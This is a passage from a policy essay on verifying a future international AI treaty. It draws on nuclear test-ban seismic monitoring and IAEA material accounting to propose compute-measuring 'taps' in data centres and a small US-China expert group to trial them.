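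The Group also had a ready supply of practice signals, because its tests relied mainly on natural earthquakes, which happen every day and reveal no military secrets. Nothing in nature resembles the training of an AI model, so the participants in an AI trial would have to run stand-in workloads themselves.

The Commission also knew what to build, because the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and lists the monitoring stations. The United States and China haven't agreed on what an AI treaty would limit. A tap that measures the total amount of computing would need a different design from one that distinguishes training from ordinary use, so an AI commission that started installing equipment now would have to guess which design it needed.

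Even a clear treaty can tie a monitoring system to old technology. In 2008 the Commission launched a large scientific review of its methods, which drew on more than 200 studies. Dahlman reports that scientists had by then built so many good seismic stations that these and the official ones together could monitor a given area far better than the official network alone. He warns that systems defined by treaty risk becoming obsolete. A treaty on AI should therefore specify what a tap must detect and let a technical body choose the tap.

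Taps are also more like on-site inspections than like seismic stations, because they require access to a working facility. The test-ban treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force. A preparatory commission for AI could have nearly every country as a member and still have no right to enter any data centre.

For these reasons, the Group is a better model than the Commission for early work on AI. Its main drawback is that it was slow. It held its first large test eight years after it began, about as long as the AVNG plutonium detector took. That is too long for AI hardware, so an AI group would need to run a small trial within about a year and repeat it on each new generation.

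### What the IAEA's methods offer

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent for each of 24 IAEA verification tools. The agency compares states' reports with what its inspectors collect and with outside sources such as news reports and trade records, which makes a false report harder to sustain.

Krawec considers a public database of AI projects, chip shipments and similar information highly feasible, because researchers could build it without any government's consent. She rates voluntary reports by AI developers as moderately feasible. She gives full inventories of each data centre's hardware a low rating, because somebody would need the power to demand them.

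That is a fair judgement about permanent monitoring, but volunteers could test the method without such a body. Nuclear inspectors use a simple balance, which for chips would be

missing chips = last count + deliveries − removals − new count.

Suppose a data centre had 100,000 chips at the last count, and has since received 12,000 and removed 3,000. It should have 109,000, so if inspectors find 108,950, then 50 are missing. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, which makes them easier to count than plutonium dissolved in acid. The operator should therefore be able to explain every gap.

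However, the balance would be less informative for AI than it is for nuclear material. A few kilograms of missing plutonium could be enough for a bomb, but 50 missing chips couldn't train a frontier model. The greater danger is that the operator could break the agreement with the 108,950 chips that are present. Inventories would therefore help with the search for undeclared data centres, but taps or some other method would still be needed to check what the declared chips were doing.

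### Who could give an AI group its mandate

The Conference on Disarmament could in principle create a second group of experts, since the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus and hasn't produced a treaty since the test ban. Brazil and Norway have proposed a similar group within the UN to study how to verify nuclear disarmament. VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) explains that the group would bring together experts from states with and without nuclear weapons to collect, preserve and advance knowledge. The group's rules might be worth copying for AI, though its members would be specialists in a different technology.

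The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, but it is poorly suited to this work. Its 40 members serve as individuals and assess existing research, and it deals only with non-military AI. It has no laboratory, and its members don't speak for governments, so nobody would have to respond if it reported a finding about a tap. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, while China voted in favour. The US objection goes beyond this panel. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

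The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has dealt with verification more directly, in a brief that CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises. The brief doesn't represent the UN's official position. It finds that it may be possible fairly soon to verify several facts about an AI project, including how much computing it used, where the hardware is and whether the developer followed safety procedures. It regards computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because training needs so much of it and relatively few companies make the chips. It also discusses data centres that several parties would operate jointly.

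An expert group could use the brief as a first agenda, and China's general preference for working through the UN might make it acceptable in Beijing. American officials could use the same technical ideas without accepting a UN mandate. But the board only gives advice, so it couldn't run the trials itself.

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. China presents it mainly as a way to coordinate AI rules and share the technology with developing countries, not as a place to test verification equipment. Three days before Li spoke, the White House published an AI plan in which it told American officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The United States would therefore be very unlikely to accept the organisation as a host, and China could object on similar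 grounds to a network made up mostly of American allies.

The remaining option is for the United States and China to set up a small body themselves. This is the closest to the direct dialogue on AI that both governments have already agreed to, although neither has yet supported such a body. China could keep promoting the UN elsewhere, and the United States would avoid giving an international organisation any authority over its companies.

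A group of two would have no referee, and countries that host large data centres might resent being left out. The founders could invite a few experts from places such as Singapore or Norway to evaluate the tests, but give them no vote and no access to secrets. They could also send an unclassified report to the UN each year.

Such a group would be cheap. If each of the two sides sent 12 experts for four weeks each year, at an assumed $5,000 per person per week for travel and time, the meetings would cost $480,000 a year. Most of the spending would be in each country's own laboratories, as it was for the seismologists.

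### What the group could do for the tap project

An official expert group would be more credible than most other hosts, because both governments would have chosen its members and approved its questions. But its consensus rule would let either side delay an embarrassing report. The founders could require the group to publish both sides' measurements by a fixed date, even if the experts disagree on how to interpret them.

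A large organisation would have serious trouble keeping secrets. All the Commission's members have a right to its data, which works because a seismic recording normally contains little that a state needs to hide. Sharing a chip manual or a list of unfixed flaws with 187 governments would be reckless. In a group of two, each government would know who had received a secret. But official experts report to their governments even more directly than university scientists do, so the group should still keep private designs and attack methods out of its meetings.

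The group would own no chips and could not require companies to lend it any. It could still arrange for laboratories in each country to test the same tap on their own machines, just as national stations supplied data to the Group of Scientific Experts.

Within the tap project, such a group would be most useful for the specification, because governments could instruct their experts on which violations mattered and what each side had to keep private. It could also organise trials of the analysis software and write the rules for attack tests. It would be poorly suited to inspecting chips after manufacture or spending months trying to break a device. At the acceptance stage, its experts could give both governments the same technical report, with each side's objections attached.

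A first trial could extend the experiment for two universities to one data centre each in the United States, China and a third country. Teams at all three would analyse the recordings from every site, and each would submit its list of suspected training runs before seeing the others'. Ringdal advised planning the evaluation before developing the system, so the experts should agree beforehand on how to score the lists and who will score them.
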